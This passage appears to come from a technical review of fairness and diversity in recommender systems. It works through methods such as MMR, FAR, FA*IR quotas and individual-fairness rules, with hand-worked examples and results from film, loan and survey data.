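*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) tested seven general-purpose chat models instead of a trained recommender, and counted how often they recommended each stock, fund, cryptocurrency and savings product. The average Gini coefficient was 0.92, and none of the models averaged below 0.90. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the exact values may be out of date. The models tended to favor different products, so a fund that one model rarely mentioned could still do well with another, though this helps the fund little if most of its potential customers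 use the same model.

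## Diversity methods used to protect providers

Any diversity algorithm needs a definition of which items count as different. In the 100-item example, items counted as different if they belonged to different genres, so a list with two items from each genre was diverse no matter who supplied them. To protect providers, a platform can keep the same algorithm but count items as different if they come from different providers or different groups of providers.

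Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*, distinguish "list diversity", which serves the user, from "fairness-promoting diversity", which brings in under-represented providers. An app might add a French restaurant to a list of pizzerias in case the user is planning a date, or because few people see that restaurant. The list would be the same in both cases, but the platform would judge its success differently.

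### Maximal marginal relevance

Many of these methods descend from maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, developed for search results and automatic summaries. A search for a news event can return ten near-copies of one report. MMR fills the list one place at a time, each time choosing the document with the highest value of:

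λ × (relevance to the query) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the most similar document already in the list)

The setting λ ranges from 0, where only difference matters, to 1, where only relevance matters. The method is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice for each place in turn and never revises it. The list is empty when MMR fills the first place, so the most relevant document takes it unless λ is 0.

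*Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations* (Karako and Manggala, 2018) turned MMR into a fairness method by replacing its similarity measure. Karako and Manggala worked at Shopify, which runs a free stock-photo service. In their version, two photos are similar if their distances from a typical photo of a man are about the same, and so are their distances from a typical photo of a woman. For one test photo, the ten nearest matches were all relevant and all showed men. Ordinary MMR could produce an even split of men and women, but then only six of the ten photos were relevant. The modified version produced the same split with nine relevant photos.

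One test photo is weak evidence, but the comparison illustrates why the definition matters. Ordinary MMR treated any difference between photos as diversity, so it added irrelevant photos along with photos of women. However, the groups here are the people in the photos, while the providers are the photographers, so a page with five men and five women could still be the work of one photographer.

### A bonus for providers not yet in the list

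Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, applied the idea to providers. They started from xQuAD, a search method for ambiguous queries, which favors documents about a meaning that the list does not cover yet. Their algorithm, Fairness-Aware Re-ranking (FAR), puts providers in place of meanings. The base recommender supplies a list of candidates for user u, and FAR fills each place with the item v that has the highest value of:

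P(v|u) + λ × τ_u × (sum over providers d of P(d|u) × [v belongs to d] × [the list has no item from d yet])

P(v|u) is the estimated likelihood that the user is interested in the item. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. P(d|u) is a weight for each provider, and Liu and Burke give all providers the same weight by default. The setting λ controls how much fairness counts, and τ_u is 1 for every user in FAR. If each item has only one provider, the formula comes down to this:

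- relevance + bonus, if the item's provider is not in the list yet
- relevance alone, if the provider is already there

With c providers, the bonus is λ × τ_u / c. An item with two providers, such as a duet, can collect two bonuses.

The personalized variant, PFAR, gives each user a different τ_u according to how varied their past choices were:

τ_u = −(sum over providers d of I(d|u) × log I(d|u))

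I(d|u) is provider d's share of the user's past ratings. With natural logarithms, τ_u is 0 for someone who has chosen only one provider, 0.69 for an even split between two, and 2.08 for an even split among eight. PFAR therefore promotes new providers mainly to people who already choose many, and it does not change the list of someone who has always stayed with one. It also does not change the list of a new user with a single past choice, whatever their tastes, which Liu and Burke list as a problem to solve.

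In *Personalized Fairness-aware Re-ranking for Microlending*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019) later rewrote the formula as a weighted mix of relevance (weight λ) and the bonus (weight 1 − λ). They used borrowers' demographic groups as the categories.

### Three places, worked by hand

Suppose a music service has to pick three songs for one listener, and the candidates come from labels A, B, C and D. With λ = 1.2 and four labels, FAR's bonus is 0.3. The table gives each song's score at each step, with the winner in bold.

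| Song | Relevance | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | **1.20** | | |
| A2 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | **1.00** | |
| B2 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| C1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
| D1 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

By relevance alone, the list would be A1, A2, B1. FAR changes it to A1, B1, C1, so three labels appear instead of two. With a bonus of only 0.2, C1 would score 0.80 for third place and lose to A2, so the listener would get the same three songs as ranking by relevance alone, in a different order.

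FAR never changes which song is ranked first. No label is in the list yet when it fills that place, so every song gets the same bonus and the most relevant one is chosen. Under the usual position weights, the first place carries 22% of the exposure in a list of ten, and FAR redistributes none of it.

### Results on films and loans

Liu and Burke tested both versions on lists of ten, chosen from 100 candidates per user. Their fairness measure was the share of all providers that appear in a user's list, averaged over users. They reported it at the point where ranking quality had fallen by 5%. With the most accurate of four base recommenders, FAR raised the measure from 45% to 69% on film ratings from FilmTrust, and from 44% to 72% on MovieLens. PFAR raised it to 65% on FilmTrust and 70% on MovieLens.

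These are large gains for a small loss, but the film data did not include providers. Liu and Burke invented ten and assigned the films to them at random. A real studio has a style and an audience, so recommending its films to people who do not watch them could reduce accuracy more than recommending an invented provider's films.

They also used eight months of loans from Kiva and treated eight regions of the world as the providers, a third definition of provider on that site after partner organizations and borrowers. The average list covered 2.7 regions before re-ranking and about 5.5 afterwards, again with a 5% loss of ranking quality. Oceania had 2% of the inventory but only 0.2% of the original recommendations, and re-ranking raised its share of recommendations. Personalization did slightly better than the uniform bonus in most settings, whereas it had done slightly worse on the film data.

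The Kiva data cannot show how individual borrowers fared. Each loan had so few lenders that Liu and Burke merged all loans with the same country, purpose, sector, size range and borrower gender into one artificial item. The test therefore recommended categories of loans and did not determine which borrower's loan within a category a lender would see.

### Where the bonus stops working

A label loses its bonus once it has one song in the list. If the list had ten places instead of three, FAR could give each of the four labels one place and fill the other six by relevance alone. Label A might take all six and finish with seven places, while the other labels had one each. FAR therefore ensures only a minimum presence, and Sonboli and colleagues compare it to the "Rooney rule", which began by requiring American football teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coach's job.

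Some later methods keep adjusting scores as the list grows. Sonboli and colleagues' own algorithm, OFAiR, returns to an MMR-style penalty. It adds up a candidate's similarity to every item already in the list, so a second or third item from the same group is still penalized. *Maximizing Marginal Fairness for Dynamic Learning to Rank* (2021) scores a candidate by how much it would reduce unfairness between groups, given the items already chosen.

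A more basic limit is that FAR does not track what other users have seen. If 1,000 listeners all have the scores in the table, FAR gives each of them A1, B1 and C1. By the last listener, C1 has appeared 999 times and D1 has never appeared, but D1 still loses third place by 0.90 to 0.85. Raising λ does not help, because C1 and D1 get the same bonus. System A has the same problem, with genres instead of labels.

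Liu and Burke's measure cannot detect this either, because it scores each list separately, as average list diversity does. A list of ten can include every provider if there are only ten, but on a site with 100,000 sellers it covers at most 0.01% of them, and any list with ten different sellers reaches that maximum. Liu and Burke acknowledge that a real system could make up for a lack of coverage later, and that this would require an algorithm that takes past coverage into account.

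FAR only rearranges the items that the base recommender passes to it. If a provider's items never make the top 100 for any user, that provider gets no exposure, however large the bonus is.

Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation*, provide evidence that correcting lists one at a time can reduce catalog coverage even as it raises a provider group's exposure. They used MMR to move each user's list toward a target share of exposure for the group, taking rank into account. They consider it an advantage that the method can adjust one user's list without information about the others. On MovieLens, with a target of equal exposure for female and male directors, the women's share rose from 6% to 47%. The variety of categories within lists also rose, from 0.22 to 0.26, but catalog coverage fell from 53% to 49%. On a dataset of online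 courses, female teachers' share rose from 8% to 53%, while coverage fell from 19% to 16%.

Marras and colleagues suggest that the method often removed items by men that appeared in few lists and replaced them with items by women that other users were already seeing. A method that adjusts one list at a time would be expected to do this. Coverage fell only slightly, and barely changed with milder targets. Still, fewer items reached any user, even as the lists became more diverse and women's share became more equal.

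### A theorem about genres and groups

FAR uses the providers' identities, but most diversity rules vary genres or topics instead. Wang and Joachims (2021) proved in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets* that this kind of diversity may not benefit providers.

Their definition of diversity starts from intents. An intent is what a user is looking for at the moment, such as a romance film. The system does not know a particular user's intent, only how common each one is. For a given list and intent:

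utility = sum over items of (exposure of the item's place) × (relevance of the item to the intent)

The diversity of the list is the average of g(utility) over all intents, weighted by how common each intent is. The function g increases more and more slowly, as a logarithm does. A second romance film therefore adds less than the first, and a list scores well if it offers something for many intents.

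Their definition of item fairness requires exposure in proportion to merit. For any two groups of items:

(average exposure of group 1) / (merit of group 1) = (average exposure of group 2) / (merit of group 2)

The platform can choose any positive quantity as merit. In their experiment, merit is the average relevance of the group's items. The rule applies only to groups, although other papers, such as *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), also use "item fairness" for single items.

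The theorem is that maximizing diversity can leave a group of items with zero utility, even though some of its items are relevant. The proof uses an example with 18 items, which could be films. Half the users want action, 30% want comedy and 20% want romance. Two groups of studios each have three films in every genre. A film is relevant only to its own genre, with a relevance of 1 if it is from Group 1 and 0.9 if it is from Group 2. The first three places in the list get equal exposure and the rest get none.

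Suppose a list contains a Group 2 comedy in one of its top three places. Group 1 has three comedies, and at most two can fill the other places, so at least one is outside the top three. Replacing the Group 2 comedy with it raises the comedy utility from that place from 0.9 to 1 without affecting the other genres, so diversity increases. The same argument applies to action and romance. The most diverse list therefore has no Group 2 films, whichever g the platform uses. If g rewards variety strongly enough, the list has one film from each genre, all from Group 1.

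Group 2's merit is 90% of Group 1's, so under the fairness rule it should get about 47% of the exposure, but it gets none. The service could fix this by showing 47% of users a list with Group 2's film in each genre. Everyone would still see all three genres, and average utility would fall only from 1 to about 0.95.

Item fairness does not produce diversity either. If the service maximizes average utility under the fairness rule, it fills all three places with action films from both groups, because action is the most common intent. The half of users who want comedy or romance then get no films in the genre they want.

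The theorem is a stronger warning than Burke's, which concerns particular items, because it shows that diversity over genres can fail a whole group of providers, and so every provider in it. But it proves only that such cases exist, not how often they occur.

### The film experiment

Wang and Joachims also tried their definitions on a more ordinary case, 100 real films in five genres. The two item groups were 20 films with black lead actors and 80 with white lead actors. A film's relevance to its genre was its average rating on the film site IMDb minus 6. The two user groups were men and women, whose tastes the researchers made up. In each of 50,000 draws, they picked 15 films at random and ranked them.

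The table gives the averages for five ranking policies. User fairness is a score that gives extra weight to user groups that the lists serve badly. Item unfairness measures how much the higher-merit group's exposure per unit of merit exceeds the other group's, so 0 is best. For the other three columns, higher is better.

| Policy | Utility | User fairness | Diversity | Item unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
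| Maximize utility | 1.518 | 1.447 | 1.016 | 0.186 |
| Maximize diversity | 1.428 | 1.390 | 1.214 | 0.185 |
| Maximize user fairness | 1.498 | 1.476 | 1.052 | 0.193 |
| Maximize utility under the item-fairness rule | 1.509 | 1.437 | 1.010 | 0.000 |
| TSFD Rank | 1.489 | 1.466 | 1.045 | 0.000 |

In this test, maximizing diversity raised diversity by 19% and reduced utility by 6%, but left item unfairness almost unchanged. The item-fairness rule removed the unfairness and reduced utility by only 0.6%.

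TSFD Rank, short for "two-sided fairness and diversity", is the researchers' combined method. It first calculates how likely each film should be to occupy each place, choosing the probabilities that maximize user fairness while satisfying the item-fairness rule. It then turns these probabilities into complete lists, making them as diverse as possible. The method removed the item unfairness but reduced utility by 2%. Because it considers diversity only in the second step, it achieved only about 15% of the possible gain in diversity.

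The researchers also distorted the relevance estimates for films with black leads to imitate biased data. Under the item-fairness rule, the films' exposure changed roughly in proportion to the distortion, so a merit-based rule like this one passes on bias in the scores but does not make it much worse. TSFD Rank behaved similarly, but the other policies, including the one for diversity, exaggerated the distortion.

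The diversity policy had no information about lead actors, and a rule to vary them would have changed their exposure. This is the reason to use providers as the categories, as FAR does, since a rule that varies genres can fail a group of studios. But a rule that varies studios can still fail an individual studio like label D, which ranks just below the cut-off for everyone.

### What diversity rules do well

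Diversity often helps less popular items, although it does not guarantee them a fair chance. Zhao and colleagues re-ranked a standard recommender's lists on MovieLens to make each one more varied. Their measure of fairness between popular and less popular films doubled, from 0.029 to 0.058, and aggregate diversity rose from 0.730 to 0.793, while utility fell from 0.298 to 0.272. A method aimed directly at item fairness raised the fairness score to 0.094 but reduced utility more.

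This seems to conflict with Wang and Joachims' experiment, but the groups were different. The most relevant films for a user tend to be popular, so a search for something different often leads to less popular films, but not particularly to films with black leads. A diversity rule probably helps a group to the extent that membership in the group correlates with whatever the rule varies.

Diversity rules also take little computation, because re-ranking does not require retraining the recommender. To choose ten items from 100 candidates, FAR calculates 955 scores per user. The loss of accuracy is limited too, because re-ranking chooses only from the user's best candidates.

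Many users like diversified lists. In Carbonell and Goldstein's pilot study, four of the five students chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task. The sample was tiny, but Sonboli and colleagues cite later research that found people generally prefer lists they perceive as diverse. They add that a person may want variety in some features but not others. Someone who lends only to women in Africa, but for all sorts of businesses, may well accept a loan request from an underfunded sector there. The same lender would probably not fund a livestock loan to a man in Asia. OFAiR therefore measures a user's tolerance for variety separately for each feature, such as region, gender or sector. In their tests, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier re-ranking methods.

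In 2021, Kiva tested a fairness measure on its live site that replaced one row of loans rather than diversifying its lists. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes the 20-day randomized test. Kiva's page shows several themed rows of loans, and the test replaced a popular row of loans to groups of borrowers with a row of the loans least likely to complete their funding that day. Logged-in users added loans from the new row to their baskets at a rate 38% higher than the control group did from the old one. For anonymous visitors the rate was 126% higher, from a much lower base. None of the other rows changed significantly.

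Kiva preferred a separate row partly because lenders could ignore it and the other rows would stay as people expected. Unlike FAR, Kiva selected loans for the row using a model that estimated each loan's chance of missing its funding from details such as how long it had been on the site and how many people had viewed it. A loan could therefore move up because lenders had overlooked it for two weeks, whereas FAR would have given it the same bonus as on its first day.

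## Group shares and the providers inside the group

If a group of providers rarely appears in users' lists, a platform can reserve places for it. This quota is easy to check, and unlike FAR's bonus, it can't be outweighed by a large enough gap in relevance. But it guarantees places only to the group as a whole, so providers within the group may still get very unequal shares.

### Minimum numbers at every depth of a list

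A quota for the whole list doesn't specify where the group's items appear. With the usual position weights, the top two places in a list of ten get 36% of the exposure, while the bottom two get only 13%. Researchers therefore often set a minimum for the group in every prefix of the list (the first place, the first two places, the first three, and so on).

The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) illustrates this with a university that interviews applicants in ranked order. Four of the eight applicants are women, but only one is among the four highest scorers. Replacing the man in fourth place (score 10) with the next-best woman (score 8) gives two women in the top four and lowers the total score from 47 to 45. The first two places would still go to men, so proportional representation at every depth also requires moving the woman in third place up to second.

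Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, derive the minimums from a statistical test. The platform chooses a target proportion p for a protected group. The first k places in the list fail the test if random draws, each with probability p of picking a protected candidate, would produce that few protected candidates or fewer at most 10% of the time. If p is 0.5, the list needs at least one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine.

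They illustrated the test with search results from the job site XING. A list of economists had a woman in first place and men in the next nine. With p at 0.4, the test requires two women by ninth place, so it rejects the list. It also rejects a list of copywriters whose first woman was in seventh place, because it requires one by fifth place. Checking every depth gives a fair list many chances to fail by bad luck, so the researchers tighten the threshold, from 10% to about 2% for a list of 100 with p at 0.5.

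Zehlike and colleagues build a list by sorting the protected candidates and the others into two queues by score. If the next place has to go to a protected candidate, their algorithm takes the best one left. Otherwise it takes the best candidate left in either queue. They proved that this minimizes the worst individual injustice, measured by how far a rejected candidate's score exceeds that of the weakest candidate chosen.

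Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, study a more general rule:

L(k, g) ≤ (number of items from group g in the first k places) ≤ U(k, g)

The platform sets the lower limit L and the upper limit U for every group at every depth, and an item can belong to several groups. The upper limit stops a group from dominating the list. Neither method limits how often the same member of a group can fill the group's place in different users' lists.

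### A filled quota and eighteen unseen providers

Suppose 20 of the 100 providers in System A belong to a protected group, and the service reserves two of the ten places for them. All 1,000 users still see the same list as each other, but two of its ten items now come from the protected group.

The group gets 2,000 of the 10,000 places, which matches its 20% share of the catalog. Average exposure is 100 places per provider both inside and outside the group. The proportion of providers who appear is also equal, at 2 out of 20 inside the group and 8 out of 80 outside it. But two members of the group get 1,000 places each, and the other eighteen get none. Coverage is still 10%, and the Gini coefficient is still 0.90.

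Always taking the best protected candidate makes this outcome more likely. If users' scores are similar, the item just behind the two winners gets nothing, as label D did under FAR. The rule is sensible for a single shortlist, where passing over the best candidate would be hard to defend.

The statistical test can fail to protect even the group as a whole. With a target of 20%, a random list of ten has no protected items 10.7% of the time, just above the threshold, so the test requires none until eleventh place. A service could give 1,000 users lists of ten with no protected items, and every list would pass. Lowering the threshold would reduce the minimums further. The allowance for chance is reasonable for one list, but chance would not plausibly produce 1,000 such lists in a row. A platform can protect the group's share by counting protected items across lists, though this would not get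 the eighteen unseen members into those lists.

### Parity and similar treatment

The most influential discussion of this problem comes from work on decisions about people, such as which credit card advert to show a visitor. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare two standards. Statistical parity requires that two groups have nearly the same average chance of each outcome. For a choice between showing an item and not showing it, the condition is:

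|average chance in group S − average chance in group T| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. The extended System A satisfies this with ε = 0, because the average chance of appearing in a user's list is 10% in both groups.

Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds but individuals suffer because the wrong members of a group are chosen. An employer looks for talented people among economics graduates, unaware that the most talented members of a minority study engineering. A firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can later claim there was no point in choosing from that group. An advertiser shows a product to members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of another who are unlikely to.

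Their own standard is that similar individuals should receive similar treatment:

|chance for x − chance for y| ≤ d(x, y)

The distance d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. If two protected songs are 0.05 apart and every user sees one of them, the other must have at least a 95% chance of appearing. The extended System A would break this rule if any unseen item were close to one it shows. A service that always makes the same choice gives each item a chance of either 0 or 1, so in practice following the rule requires rotation or a random draw.

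Dwork and colleagues call choosing the distance one of the most challenging aspects of their approach, and they want the measure to be public and open to debate. A recommender could use the difference in estimated relevance, but any bias in the estimates would then affect who counts as similar.

Parity does not imply similar treatment, as the extended System A shows. Whether similar treatment implies parity depends on how much the groups differ. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap in average chances their rule allows equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other. If both groups have the same distribution of merit, the distance is 0 and parity follows.

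Suppose that merit is 0.4 for every protected item and 0.6 for every other item, and that d is the difference in merit. The Earthmover distance is then 0.2, so the rule allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points. An average item has only a 10% chance of appearing in a list, so the service could give each of the 80 other items a 12.5% chance and the protected items none, and still comply.

Dwork and colleagues also define a version that limits the ratio between two items' chances of appearing instead of the difference. With the same distance of 0.2, one item's chance could be at most about 22% higher than another's, so the service could not exclude the protected items while showing the rest. This version protects items much better when a service has few places and many items.

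When groups differ a lot, requiring both parity between groups and similar treatment of similar individuals can force a system to treat everyone identically. Dwork and colleagues propose then keeping parity between groups and similar treatment within each group, while relaxing the similarity rule across groups as little as possible. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that researchers mostly cite Dwork and colleagues' paper for individual fairness, although they aimed for group fairness too. Their proposal suits provider quotas well because it would preserve the protected group's 20% while preventing two members from taking all of it when eighteen others are similar.

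### When fairness to each item is fairness to each group

Researchers often treat individual fairness as a stronger requirement than group fairness. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) says that individual fairness "is known to lead into group fairness, but not vice versa". Whether this is true depends on what each item is supposed to get.

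If fairness means equal exposure for every item, then treating items fairly also gives each group of providers its fair share. When each of 100 items is shown 100 times, any 20 of them are shown 2,000 times in total, whoever their providers are. The platform does not need to know which providers are women or belong to a minority, which privacy rules often prevent it from learning.

The guarantee has to cover every item, though, because overall inequality can be low even when a group is excluded. If five of the 100 items get no exposure and the other 95 share it equally, the Gini coefficient is only 0.05, but a group made up of the providers of those five items gets nothing.

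The claim fails if exposure should follow merit and the groups differ in average merit. Take the same merits as before, 0.4 for the 20 protected items and 0.6 for the other 80. The total merit is 56, so each unit of merit earns 10,000 / 56, or about 179 showings:

- each protected item gets about 71 showings
- each other item gets about 107 showings

Every item receives the exposure that the merit rule prescribes, but the protected group makes up 20% of the catalog and gets 14.3% of the exposure, which violates parity. The group rule that Wang and Joachims used still holds, because both groups get the same exposure per unit of merit. In these cases, individual fairness leads to group fairness only if both are based on the same standard for how much exposure is due.

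### When quotas select lower-scoring members

A quota can also change which members of a group get its places. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, describe a committee of four chosen from twelve candidates, with their scores in brackets:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

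The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. The highest total score is 373, for A, B, G and K. This committee includes the best men and the best white candidates, but it leaves out the two best women and the best Black and Asian candidates. A committee of A, C, E and K would include the top-scoring man, woman, white candidate and Black candidate, with a total of 372.

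The higher-scoring committee has its advantage because some candidates satisfy two requirements at once. G counts as both a woman and a Black candidate, and K as both a woman and an Asian candidate. Choosing them leaves two places free for the high-scoring A and B. Lower-scoring groups tend to be disadvantaged because their members are on the list mainly to satisfy the rules.

Yang and colleagues measure the damage with an in-group fairness ratio:

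ratio = (lowest score chosen from the group) / (highest score rejected from the group)

A value of 1 means that nobody in the group lost a place to a lower-scoring member. The ratio for women barely improves, from 86/96 (0.90) on the first committee to 86/95 (0.91) on the alternative, because K is on both. The ratio for men changes more, falling from 1 to 0.93 because E replaces B, so the alternative mainly spreads the unfairness to men as well.

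The effect was much larger in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use. Yang and colleagues selected between 20 and 100 of 5,110 respondents, with quotas for eight racial groups and two age groups. Each respondent's score was their number of medical visits. For some groups, the ratio was below 0.1, so someone in the selection had less than a tenth of the score of a rejected member of the same group. Young people and American Indians had the lowest ratios. The same thing could happen with relevance scores, although a count of medical visits is not merit in any ordinary sense.

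The researchers then adjusted the selection to raise the lowest ratio as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The quotas alone had reduced the total score by 28% to 34%, and this adjustment reduced it by another 3% to 7%. The adjustment also left some groups worse off, including white respondents under a second measure of in-group fairness.

This problem arises only when attributes overlap, as race and gender do. With a single attribute, nobody can fill two quotas at once, so the highest-scoring selection consists of the best members of each group. The exclusion in the extended System A, however, can occur with only one attribute. If its two protected items score highest in their group, the in-group fairness ratio is a perfect 1, even though eighteen members remain unseen. The ratio can be used to detect whether a worse item took a better one's place, but not whether the same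 item takes the place every time.

### Subgroups and group averages

A service can also satisfy group rules while giving whole subgroups no exposure. Suppose the 100 items divide evenly by the provider's gender and by whether the provider lives in a city or the countryside, with 25 items in each combination. A service shows only the items from rural men and urban women, 200 times each. Women and men each get half of the total exposure, as do rural and urban providers, but rural women and urban men get none.

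Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2017) named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", as Binns (2019) explains in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. One remedy is to check combinations of attributes as well, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 full combinations, most of which would be empty in a catalog of 100 items. Binns notes that checking every subgroup scales poorly and may produce results that fit the peculiarities of the data.

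Quotas for overlapping groups are also hard to enforce. Celis and colleagues proved that when items can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any list meets all the quotas is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This may matter less in practice, since Yang and colleagues solved the problems they tested within a few minutes using standard software.

A study of users rather than providers gives evidence of how much inequality group averages can hide. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) used four small language models to recommend films, jobs and music artists. They scored the quality of each user's list and calculated the Gini coefficient of these scores between groups of users and between individuals. For one model's film recommendations, with users in 12 groups by gender, age and occupation, the coefficient was 0.130 between groups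 and 0.705 between individuals. For music, the same model's coefficients were 0.162 and 0.462.

The film figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Only 38% of users had a film in their list that counted as a correct recommendation. The other 62% scored zero, which alone puts the individual Gini coefficient at 0.62 or more. With lists of ten and limited test data, some users will score zero by bad luck, and averaging over a group smooths this out. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the model would keep giving the same people poor recommendations.

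A good group score is not evidence of equal treatment within the group. Individual measures were also unreliable substitutes for group measures, because none of them consistently ranked the models in the same order as the group measures did. Rampisela and colleagues expect similar results for providers but did not test this. The extended System A is an extreme case, with a Gini coefficient of 0 between the two groups' average exposures and 0.90 between individual providers.

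### Reasons to guarantee a group's share

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to guarantee a group's share, including legal ones. Yang and colleagues mention compliance with Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which prohibits employment discrimination. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues cite two numerical targets in force in 2017. A US agency had set a goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies should be people with disabilities, and Spain required at least 40% of political candidates to be women in voting districts above a certain size. These rules concern jobs and elections, so they do not automatically apply to a shop's product listings, but a platform may adopt a similar target voluntarily.

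Past disadvantage can also distort individual scores. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues give the example of ranking pilots by flying hours. If Black pilots have had fewer opportunities to fly, they will have fewer hours and rank lower, whatever their ability. Similarly, a recommender can underrate a seller who has few clicks because few users have seen them. A rule that follows estimated merit would keep that seller's exposure low, whereas a quota based on the group's share of the catalog does not depend on the estimate.

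Individual merit is also hard to measure. If each seller's estimated merit is typically off by 0.2 and the errors are independent, the average for 400 sellers is typically off by only 0.2/√400, or 0.01. A platform may therefore know accurately what a group deserves on average without knowing what any one member deserves. However, averaging does not remove a bias that affects the whole group, such as the one in the pilots' hours.

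A group measure can also reveal a pattern that individual checks miss. Suppose a platform accepts any exposure within 10% of the average, and every protected item gets 90 showings while every other item gets 102.5. Each item passes, and no single seller could tell the shortfall from chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation when all 20 members of the group fall short.

Binns argues that the supposed conflict between group and individual fairness is mostly a disagreement about why groups differ. The same explanation can support either kind of measure. Someone who thinks different test results reflect people's own choices can compare applicants by raw scores, which is an individual measure. They can also require predictions to be equally accurate for each group, which is a group measure. Someone who blames unjust conditions can demand statistical parity, which is a group measure, or adjust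 the individual comparison. If those conditions lowered one group's scores on a university entrance test by 100 points, a score of 1500 from that group counts as similar to 1600 from the other.

This argument works well for disputes over merit. If a seller has few clicks because earlier systems rarely showed its products, a platform can correct the seller's score or reserve places for similar sellers, and either remedy addresses the same injustice. But the argument doesn't remove the problem in the extended System A. The eighteen unseen providers may have the same history and almost the same scores as the two that everyone sees, so no view about why the protected group differs from other providers would justify treating its own members so differently.

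### How far Burke's pairing holds

Burke linked list diversity with group fairness, and catalog coverage with individual fairness. One sentence in the paper has the two fairness terms reversed, but in the next paragraph Burke explicitly equates individual provider fairness with coverage.

Only some diversity rules support group fairness. A rule that reserves a set number of places in each list for a provider group also fixes that group's share of places across all lists. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich treat diversity rules as a technical means of expressing fairness aims when the rules require several groups to appear. But Wang and Joachims proved that diversity over genres can leave a group of providers with no exposure.

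A group can also get its share without diverse lists, because group fairness, like individual fairness, depends on totals across users. Suppose 200 users see only protected items and 800 see only other items, and the service rotates the items so that each one appears in 100 lists. No list mixes the two groups, but the protected group gets 20% of the exposure and every provider gets the same amount.

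Coverage is more closely linked to individual fairness, but only in one direction. If every item must get some exposure, the service has to cover the whole catalog, but exposure can still be very unequal with full coverage, as in System C. If exposure follows merit, even full coverage is not strictly necessary, because an item relevant to no one may be due no exposure. Treating the two distinctions as equivalent therefore overstates how much diversity helps groups and how much coverage helps individuals.

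Burke's proposed auction combines the two kinds of fairness. It gives half of an artificial advertising budget to the protected group and half to everyone else, then divides each half equally among its members. With 20 protected providers and 80 others, each protected provider would have four times as much to spend as each of the others. The split between the groups is a group rule, but each of the eighteen unseen providers would also have its own budget, which a quota does not give them. They would still have to win the bidding to appear, and Burke suggests that bids should depend partly on how well an item suits the user, so a provider whose items never suit anyone well enough could finish the period with its budget unspent.

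## What a fair chance for one item could mean

The budgets in Burke's auction let each provider compete for places, but they do not determine how much exposure each item should get. Researchers have proposed several standards for this, which conflict even when there are only two items to rank. Any standard also has to account for large catalogs, which have more items than a round of lists has places.

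### More items than places

Suppose a service with a catalog of 50,000 items gives each of 1,000 users a list of ten. The lists have 10,000 places in total, so at least 40,000 items get no exposure in that round, whichever algorithm fills the lists. A fair chance for every item therefore has to mean either a probability of appearing or a total amount of exposure that builds up over many rounds.

Giving every item the same probability of appearing does not ensure that every item appears. If the service fills every list at random, each item has the same probability of appearing, about 18% per round. After five rounds the service has filled 50,000 places, as many as there are items in the catalog, but about 37% of the items have never appeared because others have appeared more than once. If the service works through the catalog in order instead, every item appears exactly once in the five rounds.

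Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, use a coin flip to explain the difference between a fair chance and a fair outcome. If two equally good candidates compete for one position, a coin flip is fair before the coin lands but not afterwards, when one has the position and the other has nothing. If they compete many times and a coin decides each contest, both win about half the time, so the outcome is also roughly fair. Randomization is therefore easier to defend for a song, which a service can rank thousands of times a day, than for a single hiring decision. It is also easier to check, because an outsider can test statistically whether repeated rankings vary.

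### Equal exposure

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, use an example with two users and two items that is small enough to work through by hand. These are the relevance scores:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| User 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Merit (total relevance) | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Only the first place in a list gets exposure, so each user provides one unit of exposure. User utility is exposure times relevance, summed over both users. Item A is more relevant than item B to both users, so a service that ranks by relevance alone always puts A first. Utility is 1.3, and B gets no exposure. To share the exposure, the service can put A first on some of a user's visits and B first on others.

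The simplest standard is equal exposure:

exposure of each item = (total exposure) / (number of items)

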